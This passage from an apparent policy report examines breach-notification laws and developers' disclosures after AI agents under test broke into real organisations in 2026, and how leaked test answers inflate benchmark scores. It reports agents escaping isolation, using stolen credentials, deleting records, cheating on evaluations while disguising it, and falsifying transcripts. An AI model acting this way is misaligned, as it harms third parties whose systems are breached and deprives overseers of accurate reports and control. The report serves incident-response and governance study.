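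If the file had also contained 400 Social Security numbers, New York's law would apply because the agent accessed them. The law's examples of evidence of access include signs that an unauthorised "person" viewed the information, so a company could make a Posner-style argument that software doesn't count. That argument seems weak because the list isn't exhaustive and people at the developer also have the data.

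Under California's law, the duty to notify would depend on whether the agent acquired the numbers. A person who glanced at them on a screen arguably wouldn't have acquired them. But when the agent read the numbers, it sent them to the developer's computers, where they stayed in a transcript for three months. The distinction between access and acquisition may therefore matter less for agents than for people.

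If either law applied, the marketplace would have 30 days from discovering the breach to tell the people concerned. California added its 30-day limit at the start of 2026. New York also requires notice to the attorney general and other state agencies, but California requires notice to its attorney general only if the breach affects more than 500 residents.

### Investors and cybersecurity authorities

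Since late 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also required companies listed in the US to disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors in a public filing. Its definition of an incident includes an unauthorised event that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a company's systems or information, so unauthorised reading counts. But an incident is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

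Losing 400 email addresses and having to replace three keys wouldn't be material for a sizeable marketplace. The incident might well be material if somebody had used the storage key to open millions of invoices.

The company must file within four business days after it decides that an incident is material. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule doesn't set a number of days, so a filing can appear weeks after the discovery without being late.

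Europe's NIS2 directive is more likely to apply to the marketplace. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and online marketplaces, and requires them to report significant incidents in stages:

1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, which indicates whether someone may have caused it unlawfully or maliciously;
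2. a fuller notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact;
3. a final report within a month of that notification.

An incident can be significant because of what it might lead to. The directive covers incidents that have caused, or are "capable of causing", severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, and those that could do considerable damage to other people. A 2024 implementing regulation gives more precise tests for digital businesses, two of which matter here.

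An incident at an online marketplace is significant if a "suspectedly malicious action" has compromised the confidentiality of data related to its service, however few customers are affected. If the marketplace had discovered the intrusion itself, it would naturally have suspected a criminal and would have had to send its early warning within 24 hours. After the developer's explanation, it can argue that nobody acted maliciously. The marketplace's duties could therefore depend on who discovered the intrusion.

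An incident is also significant if it could lead to the exfiltration of trade secrets. The second credential opens the marketplace's private source code, which may well contain some. On a literal reading, the incident meets this test if somebody else's transcript contains a working key to that code, even if nobody has used the key. This is one of the few notification rules that cover a stolen key directly, whether or not the key opens personal data.

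So the marketplace should probably warn the Belgian authorities by noon on Tuesday. In most of the other regimes, replacing the keys quickly would weaken the case for telling anyone, but it probably wouldn't here, because the keys worked for three months after the agent read them.

### Laws written for AI models

The other laws apply to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

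1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control over a frontier model, if this leads to "death or bodily injury";
4. deception of the developer by its own model to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

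A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. If someone misused the marketplace's storage key and caused $2 million in damage, that would be 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold.

The agent injured nobody and destroyed nothing, so only the fourth kind could apply. That kind doesn't require harm, but it does require the agent to deceive its developer. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server, reads a file and leaves an accurate transcript hasn't done that. If it had falsified the transcript to hide the reading, as some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs, the developer would have to ask whether the falsification showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".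 A test of hacking skills isn't normally designed to make an agent deceive its developer, so the exclusion shouldn't apply to most of the tests in this report's cases, though a developer might dispute that.

The attack on Hugging Face would have to meet the same narrow criteria. No one has reported injuries from it, or losses close to $1 billion.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that trains an equally capable model with fewer operations doesn't have to report anything under the law.

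New York and Illinois have copied California's definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended RAISE Act, and SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both list the same four kinds of incident as California and use the same thresholds for catastrophe, so the marketplace's case falls outside them too.

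The deadlines differ. California allows 15 days after an incident is discovered. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. All three require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives the same date for incident reporting in Illinois.

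Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline for New York and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place, as in California. Legislators won back the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard. These terms will speed up reports of catastrophes and near-catastrophes, but they won't help a company whose keys are in a transcript, because the developer still doesn't have to report that incident.

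### "Serious incidents" in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

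The last of these might cover reading data even when nobody is injured, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. A lawyer could argue that an agent that reads 400 people's details without a legal basis causes that kind of infringement. But draft guidance from the Commission in 2025 would limit reports under this heading to infringements that interfere significantly with such rights on a large scale. Reading 400 email addresses probably wouldn't meet that threshold, though reading the records of every patient in a large hospital might.

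The definition matters for two reporting duties. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. The rules for those systems don't fully apply yet, and they don't normally cover a general-purpose model under test. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

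The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how those developers can comply. It gives them five days to make an initial report on a "serious cybersecurity breach" involving a model, and it counts cyberattacks as such breaches. This definition fits the events of 2026 much more closely than any of the American ones. The agents' attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious breach by any ordinary standard.

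The marketplace's case is harder to classify because the code doesn't define how serious a breach has to be. How serious this one looks depends on whether you count only the one file the agent opened or also what it could have done next with three working keys, one of which gives access to every customer's invoices. The code also interprets duties that the Act attaches to models on the EU market, so it's unclear how far it covers an experimental model that the developer never releases.

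### The developer knows, but the marketplace has the duty

In this case the developer caused the intrusion and had the evidence, but most of the applicable duties fall on the marketplace, which did not learn of the intrusion until Monday.

The reason is that legislators wrote breach laws for organisations that lose data in their care. They assumed that the intruder was a criminal who could not be expected to report the breach. Under the GDPR, the duty to report a breach falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For the customer list, the controller is the marketplace. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about any breach without undue delay, and the EDPB points out that the processor doesn't have to assess the risk first. If a cloud company had stored the file for the marketplace and discovered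 the intrusion, it would have had to tell the marketplace.

The developer is neither of these. It never agreed to handle the marketplace's data, so it has no duty as a processor to call.

The developer may have become a controller of its own copy, since it decides how long to keep the transcript and who can read it. The GDPR normally requires a controller that got personal data from elsewhere to inform the people concerned within a month, unless that would take disproportionate effort. On that argument, the developer would have to write to the 400 customers itself. The argument is untested for agents, and a developer in California would probably reply that the GDPR doesn't cover its internal research. If somebody later stole the transcript, though, the developer would be in the much more familiar position of an organisation that had lost personal data in its care.

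State laws in the US leave a similar gap. New York and California require a business that "maintains" somebody else's data to tell the owner immediately about a breach. This provision is meant for suppliers whose own systems are breached. Here the intruder got into the marketplace's system, so the provision fits the developer poorly, even though the developer arguably maintains the data in its transcripts.

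The AI laws do apply to the developer, but they require it to report to the government. In California, New York and Illinois, reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from public records laws. The state may pass them to other agencies, but none of the three laws requires anyone to notify the company the agent attacked. Even if the marketplace's case had met the definition, the marketplace might not have heard about it.

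If an outside testing firm ran the agent, it might have the only transcript. California's law requires the developer to report incidents involving its models within 15 days of discovering them, so a firm that is slow to tell the developer delays the report and any later steps. The developer can address this delay in its contract with the firm.

None of these laws clearly required the developer to contact the marketplace on that Monday. The developer could have fixed its sandbox, kept quiet, and left the keys working. It would have had other reasons to call, such as the risk of a lawsuit if someone later misused a key, but a notification law should not depend on them.

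### Should smaller incidents be reported too?

An earlier text from the New York State Senate defined a "safety incident" more broadly, as one of several events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One of these events was a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". This case might well have counted, because the developer asked its agent to attack a practice machine and the agent attacked a marketplace. California also narrowed its bill, limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

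Waiting for harm before reporting is risky because nobody knows at the start whether there will be any. On Monday afternoon, the marketplace can tell what the keys open but not whether anyone has used them. If it only has to report proven harm, it may have nothing to report until someone has searched the logs, and by then a warning may be too late.

How soon a warning must arrive to be useful depends on how quickly the intruder uses the stolen credential. No legal deadline could have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, because they used the VPN key within about an hour. The second group of agents used the signing key from OpenAI's package server six days after it was stolen. Suppose the server had belonged to another company and OpenAI had discovered the theft on the day it happened, 13 July. A warning within 72 hours would have arrived by 16 July, three days before the second group used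 the key. A 15-day deadline would have allowed the warning to arrive as late as 28 July, nine days after the key was used.

An authority can also find a pattern in small reports. The malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Most of their owners would have had very little to report, but an authority that received 15 similar reports in a day could have looked for a common cause.

Those who want a higher threshold mostly worry about the number of reports. The law firm CMS describes the aim of the EU's proposal as "reducing low-value notifications" while protecting people in high-risk incidents. Reports also take time from the staff who should be replacing keys. If the marketplace had no European headquarters but still had to follow the GDPR, the EDPB would expect it to notify the regulator in every member state where affected customers live. If the 400 customers lived in 12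 member states, that would mean notifying 12 regulators about one file.

The EU's proposal also includes a single entry point for incident reports. White & Case (2026) quote a lawyer who expects it to have limited impact, because one incident often triggers duties under several EU laws and the entry point won't cover all of them. The lawyer adds that a report can lead to parallel enforcement in different countries, which gives companies another reason not to report more than they must.

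Too many reports can even make an authority miss more of the serious cases. Suppose it receives 100 reports a year, of which five need urgent action, and has enough staff to examine 200. It finds all five. A lower threshold then brings in another 900 reports, of which nine need urgent action. There are now 14 urgent cases among 1,000 reports, but if the authority examines 200 at random it will find, on average:

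200 × 14 ÷ 1,000 = 2.8

The authority has more information than before but catches fewer urgent cases. Sorting the reports well would fix this. If each report had to state what the exposed keys could open and whether they still worked, staff could start with the administrator keys. But sorting reports well is hard, as Hugging Face found when its own security tools produced signals that nobody connected in time.

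A low reporting threshold could also discourage developers from searching their transcripts, since most of these duties begin only when somebody becomes aware of an incident. The obvious remedy is to require developers to search, but that would cost more than the reporting itself.

Separate rules for owners, authorities and customers would resolve much of this disagreement. An owner can replace an exposed key, while an authority can't, and a customer usually can't do much about a leaked email address except watch for suspicious messages. If an exposed storage key means an expected loss of $2,000, as in the earlier example, an hour of the developer's time to tell the owner costs little by comparison. Telling the owner is worthwhile for almost any working key, however small the incident, and it doesn't add to the reports regulators receive. There is a better case for telling authorities and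 customers only about more serious incidents.

A public body, at least, can notify authorities early even when it knows of no harm. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI stopped its tests when it discovered its agents' activity in July, and later the same day disabled access to the models and briefed authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI knew of no real-world harm but still called the matter "a serious security incident".

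### Results for the marketplace's file

The table assumes that the developer's message arrives at noon on Monday, that the marketplace replaces its keys the same day, and that its logs later show no use of the old keys. The HIPAA row applies to the clinic.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, regulator | Marketplace | Unauthorised access to personal data, unless a risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness (noon on Thursday) | Belgian data protection authority | Report advisable, though arguable for 400 ordinary addresses |
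| GDPR, individuals | Marketplace | Likely high risk | Without undue delay | Customers | Probably no notice |
| HIPAA | Clinic | Presumed breach, unless compromise is improbable | 60 days for patients; after the year's end for the department | Patients and the federal health department | Notice, unless the clinic can rebut the presumption |
| New York breach law | Marketplace | Access to or acquisition of listed data | 30 days from discovery | Residents and state agencies | No notice, because a name and email address aren't covered |
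| California breach law | Marketplace | Acquisition of listed data | 30 days from discovery | Residents, and the attorney general if more than 500 are affected | No notice, for the same reason |
| SEC rule | Marketplace | Material incident | Four business days from the decision that it is material | Investors | No filing |
| NIS2 | Marketplace | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Belgian cybersecurity authority | Probably a report, because of the source code key |
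| SB 53 (California) | Developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No report |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No report |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | Developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No report |
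| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | Probably no report |
| EU code of practice | Developer, if it has signed | Serious cybersecurity breach | Five days from awareness | AI Office | Unclear |

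## What have AI developers disclosed, and how did their accounts change?

Almost no law clearly required the AI developers to disclose these incidents, but they did so fairly quickly. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published a first account between 16 July and 4 August 2026. The three companies later corrected or added to theirs.

### From detection to publication

| Organisation | Agents active | Detected | Affected parties told | Published |
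| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (the victim) | 11–13 July | By 13 July | Users, through the public notice | 16 July |
| OpenAI | The same attack | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face, on 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July, a day after the review began | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
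| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, before publication | 4 August |

Meta and Google have confirmed incidents too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Hugging Face published an account of the incident three days after it cut the agents off, when it still did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected.

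How quickly OpenAI disclosed the attack depends on the starting date. It published two days after the alert of 19 July, but 24 days after the alert of 27 June, when its on-call staff let the test continue. It published 56 days after 26 May, around when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The earlier dates are a little unfair as a measure of disclosure, because the agents didn't enter Hugging Face's infrastructure until 11 July. They better measure how long OpenAI had to prevent the attack.

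AISI's response time also depends on whether it is measured from the alert or from when its agents began acting against real people and organisations. AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been doing this for up to three days.

Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and told the affected organisations the following Monday. Its transcripts contained live credentials from some of these organisations, which could have used the weekend to replace them. Three more days probably added little risk if the credentials had already been in the transcripts for months, but Anthropic didn't need to finish its analysis before warning the organisations.

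An early warning can help the sender as well as the recipient. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before it understood what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its own role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials.

### What OpenAI added in August

OpenAI wrote in its first post, on 21 July, that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the agents had found one surprising way out and that OpenAI's monitoring had then caught them.

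The earliest incidents in the technical report of 26 August date from May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete without internet access, so it attacked the server that supplied software packages. On 13 May, another agent guessed that a missing file it needed might be on Hugging Face and used a user's exposed token to look for it there. This was about two months before the July attack. A similar episode followed on 26 May.

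The August report also describes a missed opportunity just before the attack. On 5 July, after the package server failed, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The staff took the server offline, blocked some of the routes the agents had used, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, although the internal team had seen an agent using one in May.

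Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The July post left out the alerts that came before 19 July, though its account of that day's alert wasn't false.

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive has also needed revision. In July, it wrote that "all evidence" suggested the agents were trying to find a solution to their test, and that they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. On 29 July, Fortune still described the attack as a search for answers. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents didn't need answers, because well before the attack they had worked out how to produce the secret text for any of their tasks. The agents studied the scoring to make their cheating look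 legitimate. Hugging Face later corrected its statements about the answer keys and the length of the intrusion.

OpenAI had spent only a day or two on the question when it wrote "all evidence", much less time than the investigators later needed.

One change made the incident look less serious rather than more. OpenAI first described the main model as "pre-release", which suggested that customers might soon be using it. A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

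Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only one specified vulnerability. The full wording would help outsiders judge how clearly the agents were disobeying.

### Anthropic's two accounts

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had "obtained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data". This could mean that the model could open the database, that it read some rows, or that it copied them all. In September, Anthropic wrote that the model had "downloaded user data in bulk, and deleted records". Only the July description is compatible with an incident in which the model accessed data without taking or deleting it.

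Unless the affected company had been told more in private, it learned of the deletion only then. By that time, a backup from the spring might no longer have existed.

Anthropic promised in July to update its post if any details changed. The only update note on that page corrects the name of the test in OpenAI's incident, so anyone who reads only the July post will see the old description of the database and the old explanation of the models' behaviour.

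In the July post, Anthropic also claimed more than it had established. It wrote that the two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, but further down it wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity". That included a third organisation, whose answer Anthropic didn't yet have.

More significantly, Anthropic withdrew its view that the incidents were mainly operational failures and now attributes them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. In July it had also cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the newest of the three had stopped on its own, but the later replays suggested that it may have stopped by luck.

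The evidence of improvement in later models is better, though not entirely reassuring. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the later models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Closing one opening to the internet makes the next test safer, but it doesn't change what the model does if somebody leaves another one open. OpenAI came to a similar view in August, concluding that its incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security.

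Anthropic explains that it had been in a hurry to disclose. That is a good reason to keep a first post short, but the July post included a long interpretation of what the models had believed, which turned out to be unreliable. It also omitted the deleted account, which the transcript could have shown. An early notice should give priority to what the agent did, because owners can act on that immediately, and leave explanations of why for later.

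### "No evidence", "limited" and "several"

In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the platform). This statement covers only changes to public content. It doesn't cover whether anyone read users' private data or changed private repositories, so it was consistent with OpenAI's later finding that agents had briefly changed a private source repository.

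In the same sentence, Hugging Face described its published software packages more strongly, as "verified clean". From the word "verified", readers can tell that someone checked the packages, but not how.

AISI wrote that its investigation had "not identified any resulting real-world harm". This is better than a plain "no harm", because AISI can't know what became of every message its agents sent. But readers would learn more if they knew how many recipients had replied to AISI. The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" has the same weakness. It signals the writer's sincerity, but that knowledge might rest on a week of work or on one telephone call.

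The word "limited" is harder to assess. Hugging Face reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets", which seems fair, since it later counted five. It also reported access to "several credentials", although the agents had read 136 keys in a single object. Hugging Face may not have finished counting by 16 July, but a partial count, such as "at least 20 so far", would have given readers a better idea of the scale.

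OpenAI's technical report uses the word "limited" to describe the internal data its agents took from Hugging Face, the database results they uploaded, and the part of OpenAI's own infrastructure they exposed to the internet. Nobody can show that this description is wrong unless the company also gives the total. For keys, readers also need to know what the keys unlocked.

OpenAI said it found no evidence of any effect on the service's data or systems "beyond the use of" the user account that its agents used for storage. This easily missed exception is small for the service, but misuse of the account is the whole incident for the person who owns it.

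### Who checked the accounts?

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate, and AISI has said it intends to. METR had already urged AI companies to log incidents routinely and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or review the investigations. METR doesn't regard the July attack as a one-off because by May 2026 it had counted 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

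| | What METR asks for | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, announced in July and September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300, almost all from 7–13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
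| Models | Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Under discussion in July |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour | Origins in training excluded | Not stated |

Critics objected that OpenAI had set the dates and agreed to only seven questions. OpenAI itself asked for one of them, which was whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, since an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, but the answer also puts some of the responsibility on the test. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

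OpenAI also controlled part of what the investigators could publish. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Some critics concluded that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. One suggested giving investigators the same access and editorial freedom as the US board that investigates air accidents, and making investigations compulsory after the most serious incidents.

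The terms didn't stop the investigators from contradicting OpenAI's July explanation of the motive or reporting that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The criticism of the investigation's scope is stronger. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and that confirming its claims wasn't part of their job, so they can't confirm its account of the missed alerts. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but OpenAI hired those advisers itself, some of them to assist its lawyers.

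METR also writes that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. If it becomes the usual reviewer for all of them, one organisation's judgement will affect how the public sees most incidents of this kind.

METR's other recent work on Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither, but if it had vetoed the review, readers might never have heard of it.

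In November, METR published two documents about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell where they have to trust METR, though they still can't check the reasoning.

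In its companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer can therefore dispute a company's conclusions even when the company controls which evidence the reviewer may publish.

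None of these documents reports an investigation of the four break-ins. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on them by early December. If its eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November, but METR and Anthropic may have extended them. Until the findings appear, the public has only the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic released, and Anthropic's own analysis of why its models attacked real companies.

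### What a useful notice contains

Suppose the developer in the marketplace example writes: "One of our AI agents obtained limited access to your systems. We have no evidence of misuse." Both sentences could be true, but the marketplace wouldn't know which credentials to replace, where to look in its logs, or whether the file contained personal data.

A better notice would be only a little longer:

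> At 02:14 UTC on 8 June, an AI agent that we were testing entered your server from the address below and printed one file, whose name and path we also give. The file contained three working credentials (for invoice storage, source code and your email service) and the names and email addresses of 400 customers. We ask that you replace the credentials now. The agent's transcript is complete and shows that it opened no other file, used none of the credentials, and changed or deleted nothing. We have not yet checked the network records of the test machine. We will do so by Thursday and write to you again, whatever we find. Copies of the file are in the transcript, in one backup, and on a machine at our testing partner. Six people can open them. We will keep them while you need them as evidence, then delete them and confirm the deletion in writing.

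The marketplace can act on this at once. The time and address let an owner's staff search a few minutes of logs instead of three months, which is especially important if the owner hasn't noticed anything, like the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July. The notice cites the transcript as the basis for its claims, so the marketplace knows what kind of evidence supports them and can ask to see the relevant part. It also states that the agent deleted nothing, because an owner couldn't safely assume that if the notice left it out.

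The developer shouldn't repeat the credentials in the message, since that would make another copy. It should also use a contact that the owner can verify, because an unexpected email with instructions to replace the company's keys and click on a link looks very much like an attack.

A public notice has different readers and can omit the marketplace's name, the server's address and any weakness that is still open. It should still give the dates of the intrusion, its discovery, the warning to the owner and publication. It should also use counts instead of the word "limited", and list which records the investigators examined and what they don't yet know. Hugging Face disclosed what it didn't know well. Three days after cutting off the agents, it wrote that it was still assessing whether they had reached customer data and didn't know which model had driven them. It also told users what to do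 in the meantime.

Companies have reasons to be vague, since a precise number may turn out to be wrong and a lawyer may later quote it in court. But a company can label a number as provisional, and a vague notice can also look bad in court if the company knew more when it wrote the notice.

Corrections should appear where readers will find the original claim. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its July post and left the first version below them, so anyone can see what it added on 28 and 29 July. Anthropic was unusually frank in its September assessment about what it got wrong, but a short note on the July page would have reached people who never saw the assessment.

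Anthropic has also promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". The minimum severity for reporting will matter most for access-only incidents. If Anthropic keeps the threshold from its wide transcript search, which ruled out only other cases "of similar or worse severity", it may never disclose a case in which an agent reads one stranger's file and stops. It could still publish a yearly count of such cases without describing each one, and state how many of the data owners it had told.

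## What is lost when test answers are read, and how should their holders protect them?

A set of test answers may be worthless once an agent has read it, whereas a company can still use a customer list that an agent has read. Evaluation material (the questions, answers, scoring code and test environments used to measure AI models) is valuable mainly because the models haven't seen it, so a model can spoil it just by reading it.

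The owner can replace a test problem whose answer has been read, as with an exposed key, but doing so takes much more work. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the set. Writing and checking a new problem presumably takes at least as long.

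The loss also depends on who reads the answers. It occurs when they reach a model, either during a test or later through training. If an engineer at a testing firm reads them, no model's score changes unless the engineer passes them on. Private messages are different, because on some views only a human reader can violate privacy.

### Five routes to a misleading score

Contamination is a model's exposure to test answers, which makes its score a poor measure of ability. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the word a little more broadly and divide it into five types, according to which precautions fail to stop it. (A benchmark is a standard test that different models take, so that people can compare them.)

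| Type | What the model has seen | Example | Usual remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The test question, during training | A public test ends up in a collection of web pages | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The source behind the question | A private medical test draws on published case reports | Write questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | How things turned out | The model "predicts" a discovery made before its training ended | Ask about matters that are still unresolved |
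| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | The model solves a word problem but fails when the names and numbers change | Compare scores on altered versions |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | An agent finds the answer in a file or online | Isolate the test and review transcripts |

Keeping a test private closes only the first route, and the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly used the last one. Acquired contamination is specific to a single run of a test, so the test's author can't promise that any future score will be free of it.

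Reading an answer during a test can also lead to direct contamination if the developer later trains a model on the transcript. The reading itself doesn't change the model's weights, so the next copy starts without the answer. But a model trained on the transcript will have seen the answer before its own test, and by then nobody may remember that this is why it does so well.

### How much does a leak change?

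In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent comes across answers during a test. They gave six public medical tests to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and keeps a full record of the pages it opens. A language model then judged whether each page contained the answer, and people checked some of its judgements.

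On MedMCQA, a test built from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer online for about a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found the page and 79% just after. That jump overstates the effect, because the researchers counted a missing provisional answer as wrong. The same agent scored 72% on this test without web access.

The effect on the whole score was much smaller. If we leave out the questions whose answers leaked, the agent's MedMCQA score falls from about 87% to about 85%, assuming those questions were no easier or harder than the rest. The largest inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam.

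Some agents could gain little from finding the answers because they already scored so high without web search. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The 97% may be partly due to the model having seen the test in training, since the test has been on the web for years.

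So inflation depends on how many answers leak and how often the model would have failed without them:

inflation = share of answers leaked × (accuracy with the answer − accuracy without it)

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can honestly solve half of them. It reads the answers to 40 questions, a fifth of the test, and gets 95% of those right:

0.2 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.09

The leak raises the model's score from 50% to 59%, putting it ahead of a rival that can solve 55% without leaked answers. A model that could already solve 90% would gain only one point from the same leak. Leaks therefore do the most damage on tests that are hard for models, which developers rely on to judge whether a new model needs stronger safeguards.

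Researchers disagree about how often leaked test answers change the ranking of models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points to evidence that scores can be inflated without changing the ranking, while Angulo and colleagues point to evidence that inflation does change it, because the amount varies with a model's size. If every model has read the same public answers, the ranking may well stay the same. That is much less likely if one developer's model has read answers that the others haven't. Even if the ranking is unchanged, a developer that wants to know whether its model can break into a hospital's network needs the model's true score.

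### What the July agents obtained

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, but much of the test material they obtained belonged to CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many of its tasks. OpenAI lists these items among others:

- the 16 MB private archive that an agent re-posted in encrypted form, which held CyberGym material
- the 731 MB file, also private CyberGym material, which agents downloaded from a user's account twice by different routes
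- the ten protected rows of a model-evaluation dataset

The losses differ a good deal. If the owner of the ten rows knows which ten they were, it can drop them and keep the rest of the dataset. The archive was on a public page, but strangers needed the key to open it. The owner of the 731 MB file has to assume that somebody else's agents know everything in it.

It is still unclear how much of this material was test answers. OpenAI said in its first post that its models had obtained test solutions, but Hugging Face's summary, as quoted by Schneier, mentions only an apparent connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym "challenges and solutions". According to Dubach, Hugging Face switched to more cautious wording on 30 July.

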